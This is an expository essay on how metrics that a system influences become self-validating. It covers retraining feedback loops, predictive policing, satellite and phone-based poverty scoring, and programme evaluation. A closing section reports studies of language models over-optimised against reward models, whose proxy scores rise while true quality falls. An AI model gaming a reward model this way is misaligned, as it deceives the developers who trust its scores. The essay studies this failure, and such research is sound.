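An agency that retrains its model on surveyed consumption is partly protected, because a misleading signal loses weight once it stops predicting consumption. An agency doesn't get this protection if it retrains on a proxy for consumption, such as the proxy means test that Novissi's phone model was trained to predict. If an allocator's actions changed people's answers to that test, each retraining on new answers would preserve the error.

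Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The data that a stable model produces are always consistent with it, but they can't be used to determine how another model would have performed, because another model would have produced different data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. But both are judged by the measured outcome, so a model can be close to optimal on a corrupted measure.

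Testing before launch does not solve the problem either, because a fixed dataset cannot show how the system will change the signal once it is in use. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls this a major flaw in how people test algorithms.

### Strong feedback preserves the ranking at best

Perdomo's theorem covers loops in which the model has a limited influence on its data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when that influence is large. He assumes that the outcome has a stable part, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the current prediction. (This β is the strength of the loop, like e above.) He then adds a penalty δ that discourages large predictions, which changes the update to

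next = (stable part + β × last) / (1 + δ).

Retraining now converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty stabilizes any loop of this kind. An engineer who chooses the penalty to prevent runaway growth also determines where the estimate settles. In the runaway case, with a stable part of 1 and β = 1.2, the estimate settles at 1.25 with a penalty of 1 and at 3.33 with a penalty of 0.5.

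When there are many households, retraining multiplies every household's stable part by the same factor, 1/(1 + δ − β). This changes the absolute numbers but keeps the ranking, so a programme that pays the poorest fifth can still rely on it. An official can't rely on the numbers to report the share of households below a fixed line, because that share now depends on the penalty.

Even the ranking can be wrong if the loop is stronger for some households than for others. Hardt also works out this case. As a small example, two households have stable parts of 1 and 1.2, and there is no penalty. If the loop has strength 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second, their estimates settle at 2 and 1.2, so the poorer household looks richer. I expect uneven loops to be common in aid, because programmes reach some villages far more easily than others.

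A designer who needs only the ranking can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking then approaches the stable one however strong the positive feedback is, provided again that the feedback is equally strong for everyone. This can be slow. Suppose the stable part supplies 10% of the influence and the model 90%. The error, measured as the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the stable part, is then guaranteed to shrink by at least 10% per round. At that rate, a scorer retrained once a year might need about seven years to halve the error.

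Three successive models are enough to measure the loop. In the runaway case the first three estimates are 1, 2.2 and 3.64. The second change divided by the first is 1.44/1.2 = 1.2, which is the strength of the loop. Subtracting 1.2 × 1 from the second estimate, 2.2, gives the stable part, 1. The calculation fails if the loop or the surrounding economy changes between rounds, for example because of a drought.

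The same mathematics applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error shrinks by 10% per round. If developers instead keep all the old text in a growing pool, and a tenth of each addition is real, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Keeping old data can reduce swings in a feedback loop, but here it preserves old mistakes. With no real text, the error never shrinks. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so real systems would probably do worse. An agency that fills gaps in its household records with the scorer's estimates has much the same problem.

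### Predictive policing

In predictive policing, patrols go where a model forecasts crime, and what they find becomes new training data for the model. This is the best-known example of a system validating a metric with data it helped to produce. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built on an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac to test how extreme the effects of such a loop can become.

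Their simplest model has one officer and two areas. An urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the model draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, and puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of the same colour.

Even if crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely in the long run, so the model may by chance send the officer to one area nine days out of ten. If the officer chose areas at random, the records would converge on the true split of crime between the areas.

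Unequal crime rates make the distortion worse. If an officer's visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% in area B, the model ends up sending every patrol to area B. Area A then produces almost no records that could correct the error.

Ensign and colleagues next used data from Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use standing in for the true crime rate. Under a fair allocation between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 56.7% of patrols would have gone to the first, but in the urn model 100% went there.

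That extreme result depends on using only the crimes that police discover. Residents also report crimes, including in areas without patrols. Giving reports and discoveries equal weight leaves a modest bias in this model. The paper's formula then gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols. In the 10% and 11% example, it gives area B 54%, when the correct share is 52%.

PredPol, a commercial system that American police forces used, did less well in simulation. Ensign and colleagues ran an implementation of it 300 times over a simulated year. Its forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not converge to the right shares. It still seemed susceptible to the runaway loop even when they included many reported crimes.

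The proposed remedy is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If 90% of patrols go to an area, the system keeps only one in ten of the crimes that officers find there. With this change, both the urn model and PredPol moved towards the right shares, although PredPol stayed noisy.

These results all come from simulations that generously assume officers find crimes, and residents report them, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues concede that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might then fail. They also hold the true crime rate fixed, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume that patrols deter crime, so a forecast that sends patrols to an area would reduce the crime it predicted. Both effects could occur at once, and finding out which is larger would require field data.

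The runaway result differs from Hardt's finding that retraining recovers a stable signal, even when the model's influence is much stronger, because the data differ. Hardt assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data and that the stable part contributes everywhere. In the urn with discovered crimes only, an area without patrols contributes nothing. Residents' reports help so much because they supply the missing stable part.

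A poverty agency can make the same mistake if it sends surveyors mainly to villages with many poor households on record and counts the poor households they find. Villages with few visits will seem to have few poor people. Random visits would serve the same purpose as residents' reports.

### Links that nobody declared

So far the agency could at least know that its loop exists. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, lists ways in which machine-learning systems become costly to maintain. Several of them involve connections that the engineers cannot see.

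An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Suppose a poverty agency stores its scores in a shared database, where a phone company's software finds them and starts offering discounts to low-scoring customers. Those customers make more calls, which raises their scores because the agency's model counts calls as a sign of wealth. The company then withdraws the discounts and the scores fall again, so the two teams have created a feedback loop without communicating.

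The strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If a one-point rise in the score cuts the discount by 0.8 units, and each unit of discount raises the next score by 1.5 points, the loop has a strength of −1.2, and the swings will grow as in the table. A team that measures only its own link may see no sign of this.

In a correction cascade, one team trains a model to correct another team's model. Suppose a national scorer overestimates rural consumption by $1 a day. A regional office trains a second model that takes the national score and subtracts $1 for rural households, and its results are accurate. A year later the national team fixes its scorer. The regional model still subtracts $1, so the fix makes every rural household look $1 poorer than it is and raises measured poverty. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* uses the phrase "Changing Anything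 Changes Everything" for the principle behind this kind of entanglement.

Several models can also affect one another through the world, with no shared database at all. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that simultaneous retraining by several players converges under certain conditions. Those conditions have to cover the players' combined influence. Suppose two agencies score the same households, and each agency's next estimate is

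1 + 0.5 × its own last estimate + 0.7 × the other's last estimate.

An agency that tests its own loop while holding the other's estimate fixed finds a strength of 0.5 and concludes that retraining is safe. But when both agencies retrain from the same starting point, each new estimate equals 1 + 1.2 × the previous one, so the estimates grow without limit. Hardt's general result for linked predictions leads to the same conclusion, since any error the two agencies share grows by 20% a round.

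This kind of failure can happen without retraining. In one of Manheim's toy models, a metric tracks the goal up to a threshold and moves against it after that. No single agent can push the metric past the threshold, but all of them together can. He adds that self-validating metrics are especially hard to recognise when several systems interact, because the operators of any one system cannot easily tell which changes in their data they caused.

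## Why the overall figure can improve while outcomes do not

When the poverty figure falls after a programme starts, officials want to know how much of the fall is real. Most programmes probably raise consumption slightly and also change some signals directly, and the two effects can be separated with a little algebra.

### Two parts of a change in the average score

Suppose an agency gives a programme to some households at random, so that households with and without it were alike beforehand. For any level y of the true outcome, let p₀(y) be the share of households at that level without the programme, and m₀(y) their average score. Let p₁(y) and m₁(y) be the same quantities with the programme. The average score is Σ m₀(y)p₀(y) without the programme and Σ m₁(y)p₁(y) with it. The difference is

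Σ m₀(y)[p₁(y) − p₀(y)] + Σ p₁(y)[m₁(y) − m₀(y)].

The first sum is the part that passes through the true outcome. The programme moves households from one level of consumption to another, and their scores change by as much as the old relation between scores and consumption predicts. The second sum is the direct part. It compares the scores of households that consume the same amount, with and without the programme, so it includes any effect of gaming.

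Researchers who validate a scorer before launch compare its scores with surveyed consumption among households that have not had the programme. They learn m₀ from this comparison but nothing about m₁, so the direct effect could be any size even if the correlation before launch is 0.99.

An accurate score can also fail to follow a real gain. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested satellite-based wealth predictions in ten countries. The rank correlation with surveyed wealth was 0.71 to 0.83 across whole countries. In every country it was substantially lower within urban areas, rural areas or both, and in one country it was only 0.40 among rural areas. Much of the accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from countryside. A cash transfer can make villagers richer without making their village look like a town, so a scorer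 that relies on this difference could easily miss the gain. It might also respond strongly to new buildings that leave the villagers no richer.

### Roofs or cash

In an invented example, 600 of a district's 1,000 households are poor and have thatched roofs. The other 400 are not poor and have metal roofs. The scorer classifies a household as poor if its roof is thatched, so at the start it classifies every household correctly.

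The agency can spend its money in two ways. A $200 subsidy replaces one thatched roof with a metal one and leaves the family's consumption unchanged. A $500 cash payment lifts one family over the poverty line, but the family keeps its thatched roof. With $60,000, the agency can fund 300 roof subsidies or 120 cash payments.

| | Before | After roofs | After cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share scored as poor | 60% | 30% | 60% |
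| Share truly poor | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| Change through consumption | | 0 | −12 points |
| Direct change | | −30 points | +12 points |
| Households classed correctly | 1,000 | 700 | 880 |

An allocator judged by scores will end up buying roofs even if it has no information that the scorer uses them. It only has to try both programmes once and repeat whichever lowers the figure more. Spending another $60,000 on roofs would reduce scored poverty to zero, but 600 families would still be poor.

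The cash column also has a direct part. After the payments, 520 households are not poor, but 120 of them still live under thatch. The scorer wrongly classifies those 120 as poor, an error it did not make before the payments. These errors raise the district's average score by 12 points, which exactly cancels the real gain. It would be strange to call this gaming, since nobody gained from the errors and the families are better off. The score failed to track the improvement, but it would reflect it if the families later spent some of their money on metal roofs.

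The example assumes that a metal roof does nothing for consumption, which may understate its value. A family that no longer has to repair its thatch might spend the savings on food. If a fraction q of the new roofs lifted a family over the line, 300 roofs would help 300q families, compared with 120 for cash. Roofs would be the better buy if q were above 40%, the ratio of the two prices. Below that, the allocator would still be wrong to choose roofs, but the loss would be smaller than in the example. Even at exactly 40%, the scores would fall by 30 points when the real fall was 12.

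If a dry house is also worth having for its own sake, consumption was too narrow a choice of true outcome, and part of what the table counts as direct change is a real benefit. But somebody then has to measure how much drier or healthier the families are. Otherwise an agency could excuse any gaming by declaring that whatever its scorer measures is valuable. Cash offers a rough check on the roof's value, because a family given $200 could buy the roof itself. If most families would buy something else, they presumably value the roof at less than it costs.

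### When scores can measure a programme's effect

Economists who evaluate programmes from satellite images face the same problem, usually without an allocator that benefits from a good result. In *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024) work out when such an evaluation is valid. They assume an agency has two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the programme and each participant's signals, but not their consumption. The second is an ordinary survey from elsewhere that records consumption and signals together.

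They treat the signal as a consequence of the outcome: poverty affects what a satellite sees. Besides randomisation and a signal that carries enough information, their method needs two conditions:

- The link from outcome to signal must be stable. Households with the same consumption and the same treatment must produce the same mix of signals in both datasets.
- The programme must affect the signal only through the outcome. If it has a direct effect, the survey must include households with and without the programme, with consumption recorded for both.

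When the outcome is a simple yes or no, such as poor or not poor, and there is no direct effect, the change in the share of poor households is

(average score with the programme − average score without it) / (average score of the poor − average score of the non-poor).

Suppose a model predicts each household's chance of being poor. In a survey, its average prediction is 0.8 for poor households and 0.3 for everyone else, a gap of 0.5. If an experiment shows that a programme lowers the average prediction by 0.05, the true fall in poverty is 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points.

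Many researchers leave out the division. They train a predictor on the survey, apply it to the experiment and report the difference in average predictions, which would be 5 points in this example. Rambachan and colleagues found this method in half of the papers using remotely sensed outcomes in leading general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024. They prove that, under their conditions, the method gives only a fraction κ of the true effect (one half in this example) unless the predictor is perfect.

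The result can even have the wrong sign if κ differs between places. Suppose poverty falls by 10 points in one region, where κ is 0.2, and rises by 5 points in another region of the same size, where κ is 0.8. True poverty falls by 2.5 points on average, but the predictions show a fall of 2 points and a rise of 4, an average rise of 1 point.

A very accurate predictor does not solve this. In a simulation based on Ugandan forest data, Rambachan and colleagues used a model that ranked a well-forested patch of land above another patch 96.7% of the time. In some runs, the common method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 25% of the time. In a second simulation, based on Indian villages, the figure fell to zero. The corrected method came close to 95% throughout.

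Honest use of scores can therefore make a programme look worse than it is, while a direct effect can make it look better than it is. An agency cannot rely on the two errors to cancel out.

The formula fails in the roof example because the subsidy acts on the signal directly. It gives −0.30/(1 − 0), a 30-point fall in poverty that never happened. The agency can still get a correct estimate from the second version of the condition if it has the right survey. Suppose an earlier pilot elsewhere gave metal roofs to half of the poor households, and a survey there found that the scorer classed half of the poor and none of the non-poor as poor. In the new district, 30% of households are scored as poor. This is half of the true share, so the estimate is 60%, the correct figure.

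This depends on the new programme being run like the pilot. If the allocator gave roofs to 450 of the 600 poor households, the scored share would be 15%, and the same calculation would put true poverty at 30%. An allocator judged by scores has a strong incentive to give out more roofs, so the programme is least likely to match the pilot when the agency most needs it to.

An evaluator can partly test the conditions by estimating the effect with two different scores, which should give the same result if the conditions hold. A roof-based score would show a large fall after the subsidy and a phone-based score would show none, so the evaluator should suspect a problem. The test would not catch a program that shifted every signal consistently, for example by editing whole household records.

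An evaluator can also assume a limit on the direct effect and calculate how much the estimate could change. If predictions differ by 50 points between poor and non-poor households, a direct effect of up to 2 points could move the estimated change in poverty by up to 4 percentage points. This range is wider when the difference in predictions is smaller.

The method did fairly well in a real trial. An earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, India, randomised the introduction of biometric payment cards across sub-districts and had outcome data for 291 of them. Rambachan and colleagues used outcomes from only 136 and relied on satellite data for the rest. For three measures of village poverty, their estimates had the same sign and similar size as estimates that used all the outcomes. They also checked directly whether the cards affected the satellite data among villages with the same outcome. They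 found no evidence of this for two measures based on income categories, but a marginal sign of it for consumption, which slightly weakens the case for using satellites to track consumption.

They then returned to an experiment in Punjab that paid farmers not to burn their fields. Their analysis suggests that the common method understated the programme's effect by 47%. This figure depends on the conditions holding, because the experimental farms had no directly measured outcomes to check it against.

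### Togo, Kenya and Uganda

Togo's Novissi programme offers a more direct test of whether a poverty scorer detects a real benefit. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, followed 49,083 people who had registered and met the programme's criteria. A random 27,673 of them received five monthly payments of about $14. The other 21,410 received the same total later, without advance notice. In May 2021, before the second group had been paid, surveyors phoned people from both groups and completed 9,511 usable interviews.

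The survey found small but clear benefits. Food security rose by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07. People's view of their own economic status rose by 0.04, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.074, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the payments had no effect).

The researchers then looked for these benefits in phone records. They trained models on a survey from before the programme and applied them to phone use during the payments. The estimated effects were −0.003 standard deviations for food security and −0.013 for economic status, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Models trained on the later survey did little better, with estimated effects of 0.028 for mental health (p = 0.053), well under half of the effect in the survey, and at most 0.015 for food security and economic status.

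Aiken and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak prediction. The models explained at most 5% of the variation in any of the outcomes that had improved. Everyone in the trial was a rural subscriber whom an earlier phone-based model had classified as poor, so a new model had little difference between people to learn from.

For a yes-or-no outcome and a well-calibrated predictor, the fraction κ equals the share of the outcome's variation that the predictor explains. If roughly the same holds here, a model that explains 3% of the variation in food security would shrink an effect of 0.06 to about 0.002. Changing the machine-learning method would not help much. The researchers tried using shorter periods of phone data, using changes in phone use, and restricting the analysis to the region with the largest benefits, and the result stayed much the same.

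The payments had no detectable effect on the proxy means test even in the survey, because the test consists of things that change slowly. When the researchers predicted it from phone data with the model trained before the programme, the estimated effect was negative and statistically significant. An official who judged Novissi by the kind of score it used would have concluded that the payments made people slightly poorer. This resembles the cash column of the roof table, where people ate better but the score did not show it.

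Phone use did change. Of 824 features, 180 differed between the two groups at a level where chance alone would produce about 41. The researchers also knew that Novissi paid through mobile money, which "mechanically (and dramatically)" changed recipients' mobile-money records without anyone gaming them, so they left those records out of their main analysis. A model that used mobile-money activity as a sign of wealth could have shown a large fall in poverty before recipients had spent any of the money.

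Larger payments are easier to detect if people spend them on something visible. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* (2021) measured housing quality from satellite images to evaluate one-time cash transfers of $1,000 in rural Kenya. Recipients in the Togo trial got about $70 over five months. Aiken and colleagues describe the Kenyan estimates as similar to those from surveys but noisier. According to the Kenyan study, its approach only works for programmes that affect the built landscape. It would miss the benefits of better teaching, for instance.

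The Kenyan recipients could spend the cash as they liked, so a new roof was some evidence that a family had become better off. If the charity had delivered roofs instead, the same images would have shown little more than the deliveries. The images would have been a poor measure of consumption, though still a fair measure of housing.

Ratledge and colleagues used satellite-based wealth estimates to study the expansion of Uganda's electricity grid. Aiken and colleagues report that the results were in a similar range to those from household surveys alone. The survey estimates compared changes over time in places that gained access with changes in places that did not. The agreement is reassuring because electrification is an especially hard case. Many wealth models use night-time brightness, and a newly connected village gets brighter whether or not its residents earn more, which breaks the condition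 against direct effects. Leaving night lights out of the inputs removes the most obvious direct effect, though daytime images might still show the poles and substations.

The Indian payment-card study reasonably used night lights, because payment cards do not directly affect lighting. A signal can be valid for evaluating one programme and invalid for another, so the scorer's general accuracy cannot settle whether a particular evaluation is sound.

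### Errors that follow the programme

Gordon, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Control*, approach the problem through the scorer's errors. Let ν be the prediction minus the truth, and let X record who received the programme. If researchers use predictions in place of true outcomes, the estimated effect is off by

Cov(ν, X)/Var(X),

the covariance of the errors with the programme divided by the programme's variance. For a programme that households either receive or do not, this is just the average error among recipients minus the average error among everyone else. In the roof example the average error is −30 points with roofs and zero without them, so the entire measured effect is error.

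Large errors do no damage to the estimate if they are equally large, on average, in both groups. Small errors can ruin it if they differ. Gordon and colleagues describe three ways in which a difference can arise:

- The error depends on the true outcome, as when a satellite understates the worst air pollution.
- Something else affects both the error and who gets the programme. Wet soil might make land look more forested and also make its owner more likely to join a conservation scheme.
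- The programme causes the error. For example, farmers who receive cash might plant irrigated crops that the model mistakes for trees.

Randomisation rules out the second route but not the others. The third is the direct effect again.

In a simulation built to test how misleading the errors can be, roads had no effect on forest. Forest labels were drawn at random, but the images were made greener where roads were less likely, much as steep slopes look greener in real images. An ordinary model trained on 10,000 labelled points found a clear negative effect of roads on forest. Most of the correction methods tested gave estimates centred on zero.

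The simplest correction needs true outcomes for a representative set of cases. Researchers regress the errors in that set on the programme to estimate the bias, then subtract it. This requires a lot of labels. In the simulation the bias was 0.025, and a researcher would have needed more than 2,500 labelled points to detect it 80% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues also propose changing how the model is trained. A second model, the adversary, uses the first model's errors to predict who received the programme. Training penalises the first model whenever the adversary predicts well, which pushes the first model towards errors that are unrelated to who received the programme. A simpler version directly penalises the covariance between errors and programme. Too small a penalty leaves the bias in place, while too large a penalty may make the model produce noise.

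They tested this on real data from West Africa, with 20,621 hand-labelled points for comparison. An ordinary model's average error was close to zero overall but varied strongly with distance from a road, so the model misestimated how forest cover changes with that distance. The adversarial model's errors were close to zero at every distance, and its estimate matched the one from the hand labels. With a deep network, the penalty also improved the model's accuracy slightly, probably because it reduced overfitting.

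Their last application is less conclusive. An earlier study used a widely cited satellite map of forest loss and found that gold mining increases deforestation in Africa. Gordon and colleagues had people label 2,000 points by eye and compared the labels with the map. At the scale of these points, the original method gave an effect of 0.0018, and the estimated bias was 0.0013. Subtracting the bias would leave 0.0005, but the standard error of the bias was 0.0050, so the bias could easily be zero or several times larger. The 95% interval for the corrected effect ran from −0.0070 to 0.0083. With the adversarial model, it ran from −0.0049 to 0.0080, which is about 16% narrower by these endpoints (19% according to the paper).

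Both intervals include zero and the original estimate. This means 2,000 labels are too few to tell whether the mining study was wrong, even though the original estimate looked very precise.

Rambachan and colleagues' method can use a survey from another place, provided that the link between outcome and signal is stable and the programme has no unobserved direct effect. Gordon and colleagues' correction allows for any direct effect, but it requires measuring true outcomes among the programme's own recipients and non-recipients. Rambachan and colleagues show that this kind of correction can be badly biased if the labelled cases come from elsewhere. When an allocator's funding depends on its scores, a direct effect is the main concern, which favours measuring outcomes within the programme.

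The adversarial method also needs a separate model for each programme, because errors that are balanced for one may be unbalanced for another. Gordon and colleagues recommend correcting each model's predictions afterwards, since the training does not guarantee that they are unbiased. Their results suggest that a single national poverty map, though convenient, will mislead at least some of the ministries that use it to judge their own programmes.

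### When choosing harder does harm

An allocator can often choose from many programmes, and software can generate and compare thousands. The danger then depends on how errors are distributed across the programmes, and above all on whether a few errors are huge.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate programmes whose true effects are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points of poverty reduction. The scorer measures 990 of them correctly. The other ten happen to affect a signal directly, which adds 50 points to their measured effect regardless of their true effect. If an agency funds the 100 programmes with the best scores, it gets those ten plus the best 90 of the rest, with an average true effect of about 9.1 points. If it funds only the top ten, it gets only the mismeasured programmes, and the average true effect drops to 5 points, about the same as if it had chosen at random.

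Stricter selection helped up to a point and then undid the gain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves a similar result for a metric M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. If G is bounded and ξ follows a power law, the expected value of G first rises as selection on M tightens, then falls back to its average over all options. Only the error can make M extremely high, so an extremely high M gives almost no information about G.

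Strong selection does less harm when the error has lighter tails. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal levels off, and further selection neither helps nor harms. If goal and error are both normal, the expected goal keeps rising, although M becomes steadily less informative about which of the top options is best. The result depends on how the tail of the goal compares with the tail of the error. If a few programmes work a hundred times better than the rest and scoring errors stay modest, the best programmes get the highest scores, and selecting more strongly is the right choice.

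In the bounded case, choosing too hard does no worse than choosing at random as long as the error is independent of the goal. It can do worse only if the error and the goal are linked. In the invented example, if the ten flawed programmes have no true effect because they spend everything on appearances, the top 100 programmes still average about 8.6 points, but the top ten average zero.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence and finds that the link matters little in some cases and enormously in others. When goal and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among options with M above a high threshold m is approximately

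m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier of m is 0.8 if the error is independent, 0.71 if c is 0.25, and 0.94 if c is −0.2. The goal rises in every case, but at different rates.

That result assumes that the goal varies more than the error. If it does not, light tails do not protect the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so the expected goal falls as the metric rises. In this case the metric is negatively correlated with the goal from the start. An agency could notice this, but only if it checked the correlation across the programmes it chooses among. Poverty researchers usually report how well scores track consumption across households or places instead. In the roof example, the correlation across households is perfect before launch, but it is reversed across the two programmes because the roofs have the better score and the cash has the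 better effect.

The paper's heavy-tailed example is more extreme. The goal G follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and large errors are more likely when G is small. The chance that the error exceeds a large value x is exp(−G[(x/η)^(b−1) − 1]), where η sets the scale and b the shape (b is no longer a variance). Multiplying this by the density of G, exp(−G), and normalizing gives the distribution of G when the error exceeds x, which is exponential with mean (η/x)^(b−1). When M is very high, almost all of it is error, so raising the threshold on M shrinks the expected goal in the same way. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

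A larger b means a lighter tail, and with b = 4 the same doubling cuts the goal to an eighth. In this example, lighter tails make the goal fall faster because a large error is stronger evidence that the goal is small. The earlier paper gives a construction in which the goal can go arbitrarily far below zero and the expected loss has no limit.

| Error in the metric | Link to the goal | Expected goal as selection tightens |
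|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a normal goal | None | Keeps rising |
| Normal, varying less than a normal goal | Any | Keeps rising, at a different rate |
| Exponential, with a bounded goal | None | Levels off |
| Power law, with a bounded goal | None | Rises, then returns to the overall average |
| Heavy tail | Largest errors where the goal is worst | Can fall to its minimum, or without limit |

None of these results describes a poverty figure exactly, because they are limits for extreme selection and a share of households cannot exceed 100%. But the ten flawed programmes show that a few large errors are enough to cause the same reversal in a finite list.

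No one has published a measurement of how such errors are distributed across anti-poverty programmes, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls for research on how common heavy tails are in practice. A fixed budget gives some reason to expect the harmful kind of link, since money spent on roofs cannot be spent on food. Feedback may also produce large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes shift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the designers' metric correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the metric, at 61,099, gave a real satisfaction of only 986, while another setting would have given 56,539.

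## When a language model is optimised for another model's score

Researchers can study excessive selection much more closely in language models than in anti-poverty programmes, because they can repeat the selection thousands of times at little cost. They usually use two models, a writer that produces text and a scorer that reads it and returns a number or a verdict. A developer changes what the writer produces until the scores go up. The writer is therefore upstream of the scorer, and the writer's text is the signal.

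The scorer is usually a reward model or a model judge. To build a reward model, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, over many pairs, then train a model to predict those choices. A model judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions and sometimes a correct answer to compare against.

Developers raise the scores by selection, training or prompting. In best-of-n selection, the writer produces n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the writer's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Prompting changes only the writer's instructions.

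Gaming can happen here without any intent to deceive, as it can elsewhere in a pipeline. If a reward model scores long answers too highly, best-of-n selection will favour them even when the model writing the answers varies their length at random.

### The gold and proxy experiment

Measuring true quality throughout an optimisation run would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the true measure of quality, and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy score and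 the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the writer's distribution of answers is unchanged and grows as it moves away from the original. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

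- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and the second where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n selection reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of 25, but reaching that would take about 200 billion answers per question. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the previous one.

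The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a developer who sees only that score can't easily work out how much of it is false.

Larger proxies lost less of their gain to over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A writer with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to limit over-optimisation. In this experiment the penalty helped no more than stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

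Gao and colleagues also considered which of the four variants of Goodhart's law explained the fall in the gold score. Independent normal noise in the proxy would slow the score's rise but not reverse it, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those data.

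The researchers did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for stronger models. The experiment also leaves out the mistakes people make when comparing answers, which a developer using real raters would face as well.

### Evidence from newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused this design with newer models to test how much additional preference data helps. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

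That is very slow growth, and a short argument explains it. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. Suppose the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The best that anyone can do with the data is to pick the best of about 2pM answers, which gains at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

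A second limit, σ√(2K), applies to any writer that stays within a KL divergence of K. The smaller limit binds. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first limit by only 37%.

For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The evidence for the square root is stronger with larger proxies. With noisy labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%.

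Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log M. This is sensible, but they located each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with real users doesn't have. The developer must instead pay people to rate answers along the way. Aouad and colleagues also tested selection and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a model to write answers.

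Their proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its average gold reward given the comparisons so far. The expected gold score then equals the expected proxy score however hard anyone optimises, so the gain levels off and never reverses. On this reasoning, the fall in the 2022 curves is avoidable in principle. It happens because real proxies give high scores to unfamiliar answers without evidence that they are good.

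Quality can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed during reinforcement learning while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Of the examples the model got right before training, 141 counted as wrong afterwards, and only four changed from wrong to right. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

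The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often averages this figure over word fragments, so it may not be comparable with the 2022 experiment's figures for whole answers. Even so, a low reading evidently did not rule out over-optimisation.

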